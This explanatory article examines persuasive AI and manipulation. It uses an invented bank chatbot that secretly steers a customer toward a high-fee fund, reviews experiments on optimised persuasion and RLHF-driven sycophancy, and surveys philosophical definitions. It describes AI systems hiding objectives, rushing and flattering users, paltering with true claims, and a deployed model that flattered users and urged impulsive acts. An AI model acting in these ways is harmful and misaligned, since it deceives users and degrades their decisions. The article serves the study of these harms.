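# Persuasive AI and manipulation: when optimised persuasion becomes a harm that the persuaded person cannot easily detect

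## What do persuasion, manipulation and optimisation mean here?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Research on it mostly concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to write a fitting continuation of any text they receive. People ask these chatbots about politics, health, shopping and money, and in typed conversation the best of them now change more minds than expert human persuaders. Some of that influence comes from giving people good reasons, but some may come from bypassing their judgement, which is roughly what researchers mean by manipulation. The person being persuaded cannot always tell which is happening.

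### One conversation, four ways

Maya, an invented customer, is thirty and has £10,000 in savings. She asks the chatbot in her bank's app where to put the money. The bank sells two funds. The steady one gains about 8 per cent in a good year and loses about 2 per cent in a bad one, while the risky one gains or loses about 25 per cent. (The figures follow two fictional funds written for an experiment at Google DeepMind; see Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.) The bank earns higher fees on the risky fund, so it has instructed the chatbot to favour that fund. Maya doesn't know this. The chatbot therefore has a hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues in the conversation without telling the person it is talking to.

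Suppose the chatbot ignores the instruction and only informs Maya. It lists the good and bad years of both funds, calculates that one good year followed by one bad year would leave her with £10,584 in the steady fund or £9,375 in the risky one, and adds nothing else. Maya may well change her mind after reading this, but that was not the aim.

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does, whether by fair or unfair means. In the next version, the chatbot tells Maya that the bank earns more from the risky fund and would like her to choose it. It then argues that she will not need the money for decades, has a secure job, and can afford to sit out some bad years. Maya can check each reason and reject any that fail. This is rational persuasion, which works by giving a person evidence and reasons that they can examine and reject. Akbulut and colleagues also require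 the persuader's goals to be transparent, so under their definition the same argument would be a doubtful case if the chatbot left out the bank's interest.

If the chatbot instead falsely tells Maya that the risky fund has never had a losing year, that is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Maya may still reason correctly, but she is reasoning from a false premise.

In the last version, the chatbot writes nothing false. It compliments Maya on her sharp questions, asks whether somebody so capable wants a fund for the timid, and truthfully reminds her three times that a discount on the fees ends at midnight. These messages appeal to her pride and her fear of missing out, and they give her one evening to make a decision she would otherwise have considered for a week. This is manipulation, which means influence that works by tricking, pressuring or bypassing a person's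 reasoning, though accounts differ on exactly what makes influence manipulative.

This classification comes largely from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which treats persuasion as a broad category that includes rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception as a special case of manipulation. By these definitions, the lie about losing years is both deception and manipulation, while the flattery and hurry are manipulation without deception. Some other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, and others extend it to force and threats.

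Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threat, as the bank would if it froze Maya's account until she bought the fund. Nudging changes how the options are laid out, as the app would if it ticked the risky fund by default and left her to untick it.

Real conversations are harder to classify than Maya's because they can mix fair persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise but also shames the client about their body. A sales chatbot could easily make a fair point about Maya's long horizon in one message and use the midnight deadline in the next. A single tactic is therefore usually easier to label than a whole conversation.

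The definitions also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong of undermining someone's reasoning, whatever the result. If Maya gives in to the rush and buys the risky fund, the chatbot has done her this harm even if the market has a good year and she ends up £2,500 richer. Outcome harm is the damage done when the resulting belief or choice is bad for the person. It can occur without manipulation. If the chatbot had argued openly and Maya had then lost £2,500 when the market fell, she would have suffered outcome harm without being tricked.

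### How a model comes to persuade

The bank in the example needed only an instruction. Companies that deploy a model usually write a prompt for it, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested such prompts in a real shopping task in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants chose an e-book with a chatbot's help, and the researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. One prompt told the model to push the sponsored titles, and another told it to do so while concealing it. A prompt can also prescribe a method. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible with prompts that named a strategy, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence.

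A developer can go further and use records of which messages changed people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had measured participants' opinions before and after tens of thousands of conversations, so they knew which ones had been persuasive. They further trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a reward model, which scores another model's output, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. Whether a reply was true played no part in this selection. *Artificial Influence* (2023) likens this kind of selection to employing a team of speechwriters and using whichever speech should work best on the audience. These methods are examples of optimised persuasion, which is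 persuasion produced by selecting or training messages for their measured effect on people's beliefs, choices or approval.

Persuasive habits can also arise by accident, from training on human approval. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Raters compare two replies and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each reply a score r that reproduces the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that they prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If raters favour replies that agree with them, the scores inherit that bias and the adjustment can amplify it, a result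 usually called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light optimisation, a chatbot agrees more with users' false beliefs when replies that agree with those beliefs score higher on average than replies that correct them. If Maya had already been keen on the risky fund, a sycophantic chatbot might have encouraged her even if no bank had been using it to sell the fund.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, according to the company's account in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour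 to too much attention to short-term feedback.

Human raters prefer agreeable replies only slightly, which is limited evidence that people simply reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the replies in three public collections of human ratings. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right. How much this slight preference matters depends on how hard the developer optimises a model for it.

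### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments with a similar design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a typed conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that talked about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they rated the same stance again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. The neutral chat serves as the control because people's answers drift a little between two ratings even when nobody has tried to persuade them.

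The basic result is a percentage-point shift. Imagine that Maya and several hundred others rate the statement "the risky fund is right for me". The average rises from 40 to 52 in the group that talks to the persuading chatbot, and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two rises, 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. Published analyses estimate the same kind of difference with regression models that also adjust for things like the topic. Everybody might have moved by 9 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 90, so a 9-point shift does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides.

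Because chance affects who ends up in a sample, researchers report a confidence interval around the estimate. In the policy experiment, AI persuaders beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 6.7 to 9.7. If the researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true difference. The interval here is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. An estimate of 1 point with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 would be compatible with no difference. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many participants.

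Some experiments count people who did something and report an odds ratio. Akbulut and colleagues ran a task very close to Maya's, in which participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, before and after hearing a case for one of them. Among those who initially favoured the other fund, 327 of 502 switched after talking to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. In the comparison group, which read information cards, 153 of 435 switched. The odds of switching are the number who switched divided by the number who did not, which gives 327/175, or 1.87, for the model and 153/282, or 0.54, for the cards. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, 3.44, with an interval from 2.63 to 4.51. An odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. The share of people who switched was 35 per cent with the cards and 65 per cent with the model, which is less than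 double, so it is easy to read too much into an odds ratio of 3.44.

The measured effect depends on the choice of control. The information cards in the fund task were one-sided, so the 3.44 measures what a conversation with the model added to reading biased material. The same model would probably have looked more persuasive against a neutral chat. Figures from experiments with different controls therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

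None of these numbers shows how the change came about. Maya's rating might rise by 9 points because of a good argument, a lie or a midnight deadline. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, which they count in the transcripts.

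### Three questions

The lie about the fund's record is an easy case of manipulation. The midnight discount is harder to classify because every statement in that conversation was true, and philosophers disagree about what exactly was wrong with it.

Maya sees the messages but not the bank's instruction, so she may be unable to detect manipulation. A trained evaluator with the transcript might detect it, or might find the messages as reasonable as she did. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulative outputs as difficult to identify and evaluate, and reports that researchers have only a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works.

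Optimised persuasion can also make expert judgement less reliable. Suppose Maya asks a financial adviser, who spends an hour with the same chatbot and comes away convinced that the risky fund is right for Maya. An expert's conviction is normally good evidence, because experts are harder to convince of false things than of true ones. But if a chatbot can convince the adviser about equally well whether or not the fund is right for Maya, the adviser's conviction is very weak evidence, and Maya cannot tell this from how confident the adviser sounds.

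## When does influence become manipulation, and what makes it a harm?

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. Most would say that Iago manipulates Othello when he talks him into a jealous rage, and that someone who wins an argument with good evidence isn't manipulating anyone. Much of the influence that chatbots have on people falls between these two cases, and whether it counts as manipulation depends on which definition is used.

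Four cases show the conflicts. In the first, which the philosopher Anne Barnhill described in 2014, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear. He knows that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Mike hides nothing, and Janice cancels the trip.

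Next, suppose the bank's chatbot tries to sell Maya the risky fund, as instructed, but gives her only true and relevant facts that together describe the fund fairly. (True facts can also mislead, which is a separate problem.) Only the chatbot's goal is covert, because it doesn't tell her about the instruction.

A chatbot can also learn to flatter users without anyone planning it. If a developer trains it on users' thumbs-up ratings and users reward praise, it might tell a man that his weak business plan is brilliant.

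The last case comes from Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry published in 2018 and revised in March 2026. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Noggle doesn't specify the tactic. Suppose Irving secretly exploits her fear by making a return sound more dangerous than he believes it is.

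### Getting round a person's reasoning

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning would distinguish it from rational persuasion, but would exclude almost all real manipulation. The definition would fit subliminal adverts if they worked as well as people imagine, because viewers would want a Coke without having weighed anything up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including nagging, guilt trips, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement), and none of them bypasses reasoning completely. Someone who is guilt-tripped into changing their plans, for example, probably still thinks about the decision.

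A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which covers far too much. Gruesome pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell smokers nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people usually take a credible witness's word without consciously deliberating about it, and this does not make the witness a manipulator. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, doubts that the contrast between rational and non-rational influence can work at all, because the two are so entangled in practice.

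Several philosophers therefore hold that manipulation damages a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits Irving's case well, since Tonya has excellent reasons to stay away but he gets her to act on an exaggerated one. It is less clear which reasons count, because what is prudent for a person, what is moral and what the person thinks best can differ.

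The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts a looser definition. His *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He claims only that this captures many cases. He wants a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that.

### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions all have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. On this account, manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs, baseless suspicions and irrational emotions. The midnight discount was manipulative in the same sense. Every word about it was true, but the reminders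 drew Maya's attention to a small saving and away from the chance of losing a quarter of her money.

Whether Mike counts as a manipulator depends on how the ideals are set. He believes that a daughter who worries her parents this much ought to feel extremely guilty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standards, so Mike is not manipulating her, however badly he has misjudged the situation. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which he is a manipulator if the guilt is excessive. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

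Her own definition of manipulation, also from 2014, is direct influence that makes someone fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against that person's self-interest, or probably are in the present context. It doesn't depend on what the influencer intended, which will matter for software. Irving is a borderline case because the definition does depend on the target's interests. His scare tactic is good for Tonya, so it counts as manipulation only because exaggerated fear is typically bad for people.

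A lot of manipulation seems to involve no trickery. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't misleading anybody. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset her. The intimidated patient takes it without being convinced. They concluded that manipulation can be a kind of pressure that falls short of coercion. Two later writers said coercion involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

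Not all influence fits on a single scale with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation in between. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which is neither an argument nor a threat, and isn't manipulation either. Manipulation also doesn't require pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without putting any on him. Most philosophers who write on the subject claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

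Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover nearly every case, but Klenk thinks it would cause practical problems. A disclaimer may be enough to counter hidden influence, but it does nothing for people who can already see what is pressuring them. A company that promised to prevent manipulation would have to say which kind it meant.

Noggle has since tried to find what trickery and pressure have in common. According to his Mistake Account, which he defended in a 2025 book and takes up again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), both cause mistakes, since trickery makes people adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion and pressure makes them act against their better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because a parent who buys a child a phone after a month of nagging may have sensibly decided that a quiet house is worth the money.

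Cohen has given up looking for an element common to all manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 book treats manipulation as a matter of resemblance to clear examples, united by the metaphor that the manipulator seems to operate a person like a machine. The resemblance is stronger when the influence gets inside someone's head, exploits a psychological weakness, is opaque or has effects the person doesn't want. On this account, none of these features is essential, and no sharp boundary separates manipulation from ordinary influence.

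### Must manipulation be hidden?

Many people would say that manipulation differs from other influence because its victims don't see it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) builds this into its definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it, even if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision.

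The definition explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them. It also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both open. And it accounts for the particular worry about online services, which can gather data on people's weaknesses and act on it without anyone noticing.

Mike's guilt trip looks like a counterexample. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They argue that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they consider that fact as an ordinary part of their decision, and the manipulation has failed.

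But knowing about an influence doesn't always protect someone from it. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children but sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but they still make her doubt herself. Klenk also borrows a case from Moti Gorin, in which a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding what he is trying to do. She relapses during a stressful time, and he gets the job. He neither deceived nor forced her, but it would be odd to say that he didn't manipulate her.

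Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is no longer manipulating once the buyer sees through him, even by a lucky guess, although the salesman has done exactly the same thing. The definition also encourages governments to educate potential victims when they should regulate the people who exploit them. Its defenders could require only *attempted* concealment, and Susser and colleagues do at one point call the attempt central. That would cover the salesman but not the drinking colleague, who never tried to conceal anything.

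Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that if people are aware of an influence, it is persuasion when they meaningfully agree to it and coercion when they don't. Janice's case fits neither description, because she doesn't welcome the guilt but her father has left her free to go to New York.

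Some of this disagreement comes from the word "hidden", which can apply to a tactic, a goal or an effect. A tactic is hidden when people don't notice how it influences them, as when a cafeteria puts the healthier food at eye level. A goal is hidden when they don't know what the influencer wants, which in the bank's case is higher fees. An effect is hidden when they don't notice that they have changed, which could easily happen to a man whose opinion of his own business sense rises over months of praise. Mike hides none of these. The bank's chatbot hides only its goal, as long as it sticks to fair facts. If it also used the midnight deadline, telling Maya about the fees would reveal the goal but leave her just as rushed.

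Manipulation need not be hidden, although hiding it makes it harder to resist. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails for guilt trips. That seems about right. An inspector who looked only for concealment would miss a chatbot that openly told its user every evening how lonely it would be without him.

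### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition depends on why the influencer chose a particular method. In his view, people act manipulatively if they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and don't care whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do so. He first called this "carelessness", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he changed the word to "indifference" because manipulators often plan with great care. A rough test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

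Influence can be manipulative even when the person has good reasons to do what the influencer wants. Parents who trick a toddler into her coat may know that she has good reason to wear it, but they are still manipulating her if they chose the trick only because it works. Klenk accepts that much parenting and selling will count as manipulation, but he doesn't use the word to imply that the influence is wrong.

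Optimised persuasion fits this definition very closely. A system that always sends the reply with the highest predicted effect on opinion selects replies without regard to whether their reasons are good, even when the reply it selects happens to be a sound argument. Claudia Mills argued in 1995 that a manipulator uses reasons only as a means of influence, so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Such a system would switch to bad reasons as soon as they worked better. That is a good reason to distrust it, but it doesn't tell Maya which of tonight's messages to ignore.

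The table applies the definitions to the four cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the wording, since the authors did not discuss all four.

| What makes influence manipulative | Mike's open guilt trip | The bank's covert goal, true facts | Flattery learned from ratings | Irving frightens Tonya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason completely | No | No | No | No |
| It is non-rational | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
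| It fails to respect reflective choice (*Defining Manipulation*) | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| It aims to induce a faulty mental state (Noggle, 1996) | No, by Mike's own standards | Only if the chatbot poses as neutral | No, nobody aims at a mistake | Yes |
| It induces a mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or Janice acts against her better judgement | Only if Maya thinks the advice is neutral | Depends on whether intent is necessary | Yes |
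| It induces faulty states against the person's interests (Barnhill) | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Only if Maya thinks the advice is neutral | Yes | Borderline |
| It applies pressure short of coercion | Yes | No | No | No |
| It is covert, intentional and exploits a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | No | Probably not, as it exploits no weakness | No, as nobody intends it | Yes |
| It is indifferent to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, if the facts are there only because they sell | Yes | Yes |
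| It resembles operating a machine (Cohen) | Partly | Weakly | Partly | Partly |

Several verdicts on the bank's chatbot depend on whether Maya thinks it is a neutral adviser, as a customer using her own bank's app easily might. If she does, she has a false belief about who is advising her, even if all her beliefs about the fund are true. Mike is a harder case for Klenk than the table suggests. Klenk counts him as a manipulator, but a father's distress is arguably a real reason to stay at home, and Mike may have mentioned it to offer that reason.

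The verdicts on flattery matter most for AI. A definition written with online technology in mind excludes it, because of the word "intentionally".

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Human manipulators don't always have a clear intention either. Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it is enough for manipulation. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan is still manipulating them, manipulation doesn't require conscious intent.

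Software can produce cases like Joan's in large numbers. Klenk mentions tools that show a website's visitors different designs, measure which does best and automatically adopt it. The chosen design might make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, even though the site's owner asked only for more sales. If manipulation required intent, this page would be manipulative if a person had designed it but not if software had selected it, even though the customer trying to cancel would face the same difficulty.

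Other writers still require intent but look for it elsewhere. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that the law could impute intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. Some philosophers say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". Klenk replaces intention with function. In the example from Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), YouTube's recommender system optimises for engagement, so its influence on viewers is not accidental, even if the system has no intentions.

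This solution could make every AI system count as manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, since most of them could not grasp what a reason is. By 2024 he was treating that result as a problem, because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. He suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a gap between them as a sign of indifference. Someone could try this with current language models, for example by asking the flattering chatbot for a frank list of the business plan's weaknesses and comparing the list with what it told the man. In the same article, Klenk described AI tuned for effective influence as a possible future development. AI has since been tuned this way, using the reward model that scored replies by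 their predicted effect on opinion.

Carroll and colleagues describe four things that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how anyone could measure them, but they do not settle on a definition. A system has an incentive to change people if changing them increases the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender's choice of post affects the user's state of mind, which affects how much reward the system collects from later posts. The incentive exists if there is such a causal path from the system's action to its reward through the user's mind, though the system may fail to act on it, for instance because it had too little training. Manipulative behaviour can also appear without such an incentive, since language models learn from novels and web pages in which people manipulate each other.

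They define intent functionally, so a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition leaves open whether the system has a mind, and it does not excuse the system's designers. They also discuss a proposal by Henry Ashton that has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The flattering chatbot had alternatives, and in training it benefited from approval. It is much harder to establish whether the chatbot foresees that praise will win approval, because a language model's expectations are hard to observe from outside.

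A more practical test is to change the circumstances and see whether the chatbot's behaviour adapts. Suppose a tester tells the chatbot that this user despises compliments. If it keeps praising him, the praise looks like a habit. If it switches to whatever he does like, it seems more likely to be pursuing his approval, though a considerate assistant would also adjust its tone.

Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including intent in a definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. Without intent in the definition, a single random experiment by a system in training could count as manipulation, but nobody yet knows how to measure intent. How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Intent is important for deciding whom to blame, but the man with the bad business plan is equally misled whether or not there was intent.

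### What makes manipulation wrong

Manipulation often harms people, but harm can't be all that is wrong with it. If Irving manipulates Tonya and she is better off as a result, many people would still prefer that he had helped her honestly. Philosophers call this kind of wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

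One explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. Susser and colleagues compare its victims to puppets. Irving's case is difficult for this view because he helps Tonya carry out a decision she made autonomously. Its defenders can answer that he reduces her autonomy in the short term but increases it overall. Sarah Buss objects more generally that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not want to be rid of it entirely, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, also hold that a person can be fully autonomous and manipulated at the same time. They conclude that researchers would have to show by experiment, not by definition, that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

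Another explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it is disrespectful. Following Kant, many philosophers think it is wrong to treat a person as a mere tool. In Renzo's more precise version, manipulators use another person's ability to reason for the manipulators' own ends. Even Irving does this, because he imposes his aim of keeping Tonya safe instead of leaving the choice to her. The idea is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may have no attitude towards anyone. The disrespect would have to be the bank's in Maya's case, and in the flattery case it would have to lie in the developer's failure to take enough care.

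Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so the result is likely to be worse when an outsider's choice displaces theirs. This reason doesn't depend on attitudes. Maya may be planning to buy a flat next year, for example, and a chatbot could hurry her into the risky fund before she mentions it. The argument weakens as the outsider's knowledge improves. If an AI system could predict what would suit Maya better than she could, manipulating her could still wrong her, but the explanation would have to rest on autonomy or respect.

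Not everybody accepts that manipulation is wrong in itself. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that it isn't even *pro tanto* wrong, because no relevant fault, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. For example, he counts soothing an insecure person by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly as manipulation, and few people would object to that. Sophie Gibert thinks that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Both positions depend partly on how broadly one defines manipulation, but on either view, a critic who calls a chatbot manipulative would still need to say what is wrong with what it did.

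### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from how a person is influenced, from outcome harm, which comes from the result. They take the more common view that manipulation always does some harm to a person's autonomy or thinking. In their scheme, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still end badly when somebody lacks a crucial piece of information. For example, an AI system might give someone excellent reasons to cook a nutritious meal for a child who, unknown to everyone, is allergic to one of the ingredients. Arguments in technical language that the listener cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion, and they regard such arguments as manipulation in disguise.

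El-Sayed and colleagues define AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition doesn't require intention or concealment, so flattery that a chatbot learned from ratings can qualify. They class flattery and sycophancy as ways of building trust and rapport, which they think carry some inherent risk of process harm because a chatbot that seems fond of its user creates an illusion of feelings it does not have. They see little such risk in personalisation by itself, since fitting a good argument to a particular person can be part of reasoning with that person.

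Under this definition, Irving does Tonya process harm even though the outcome is good. If the bank's chatbot sticks to fairly presented facts, it does Maya no process harm, unless omitting the fees counts as misrepresentation.

El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to the process of persuasion, partly because company policies have mostly dealt with outcomes, such as content that encourages self-harm. Outcomes are hard to judge in advance, since advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They are also hard to judge afterwards, because one has to know how the person would have fared otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's beliefs and preferences change anyway, often for the better, and that a system that chooses maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe. Process harm is easier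 to act on, and preventing it should also prevent some bad outcomes, since people whose judgement is impaired are more likely to choose badly.

The authors also claim that process harms are less contestable than some outcome harms, because there is a wide consensus against manipulation. Cohen and Buss don't share that consensus, and even people who do might disagree about whether Mike or the bank's chatbot had manipulated anyone.

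## Can someone be manipulated with true statements?

It is easy to say what is wrong with a lie or a midnight deadline, but harder when a chatbot gives Maya only accurate, relevant evidence and chooses each piece for its effect on her. Each sentence would pass a fact-check, and Maya would be responding to evidence, as people do in rational persuasion.

True statements can mislead people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT‑4o, when limited to true claims, still found largely effective ways to promote conspiracy theories. The paper calls this technique paltering, which means using truthful statements to create a false impression. In a marketplace task in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), paltering by an assistant trained on human feedback harmed users' decisions more than unverified claims did.

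But choosing evidence for its effect doesn't always mislead. In one economic model, a persuader chooses evidence this way and gets what he wants, yet the listener ends up with no false beliefs.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is 0.5 or higher. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full result.

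Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all of them because the probability of guilt, 0.3, is below her threshold. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation whose errors favour conviction.

He wants as many "guilty" results as possible, provided that the judge still convicts on them. All 30 guilty defendants should get that result, since each of them adds a conviction and also makes the result more believable. He can then let some innocent defendants get it too. If a share x of the innocent do, the result covers 30 guilty people and 70x innocent ones, and the probability that someone with a "guilty" result really is guilty is

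30 / (30 + 70x).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 70x is no more than 30, so the largest share he can get away with is x = 3/7. That adds 30 innocent people to the 30 guilty ones. The judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent. (The model assumes that she convicts when the probability is exactly 0.5. With a share slightly below 3/7 there would be no tie to break.)

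The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she isn't wrong about anything. Half of the defendants she gives a 0.5 probability of guilt are guilty. When the result is "innocent", she is certain that the defendant is innocent, and she is right, because no guilty person gets that result. The prosecutor also hasn't made her more suspicious on average. She ends up at 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and at 0 in the other 40 per cent, which averages 0.3, the probability she started with. Bayes' rule guarantees this match for any investigation that she understands.

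The prosecutor controls how the judge's suspicion is spread across the defendants, and he puts just enough on 60 of them for her to convict them. He has this advantage because she must choose between two verdicts. If she could instead impose a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated.

The evidence also doesn't make the judge more accurate. If she had acquitted everybody, she would have been right about 70 defendants. After the investigation, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, and 30 innocent people are convicted as a result.

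Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. Klenk might count it, since the prosecutor designed the investigation for its effect. So might the philosopher Moti Gorin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even when it leaves a person's rationality intact. But it is odd to say that the prosecutor has tricked the judge when she could describe the whole scheme. It seems better to say that he steers her by limiting what she can find out. The outcome harm is serious, but it falls on the innocent defendants.

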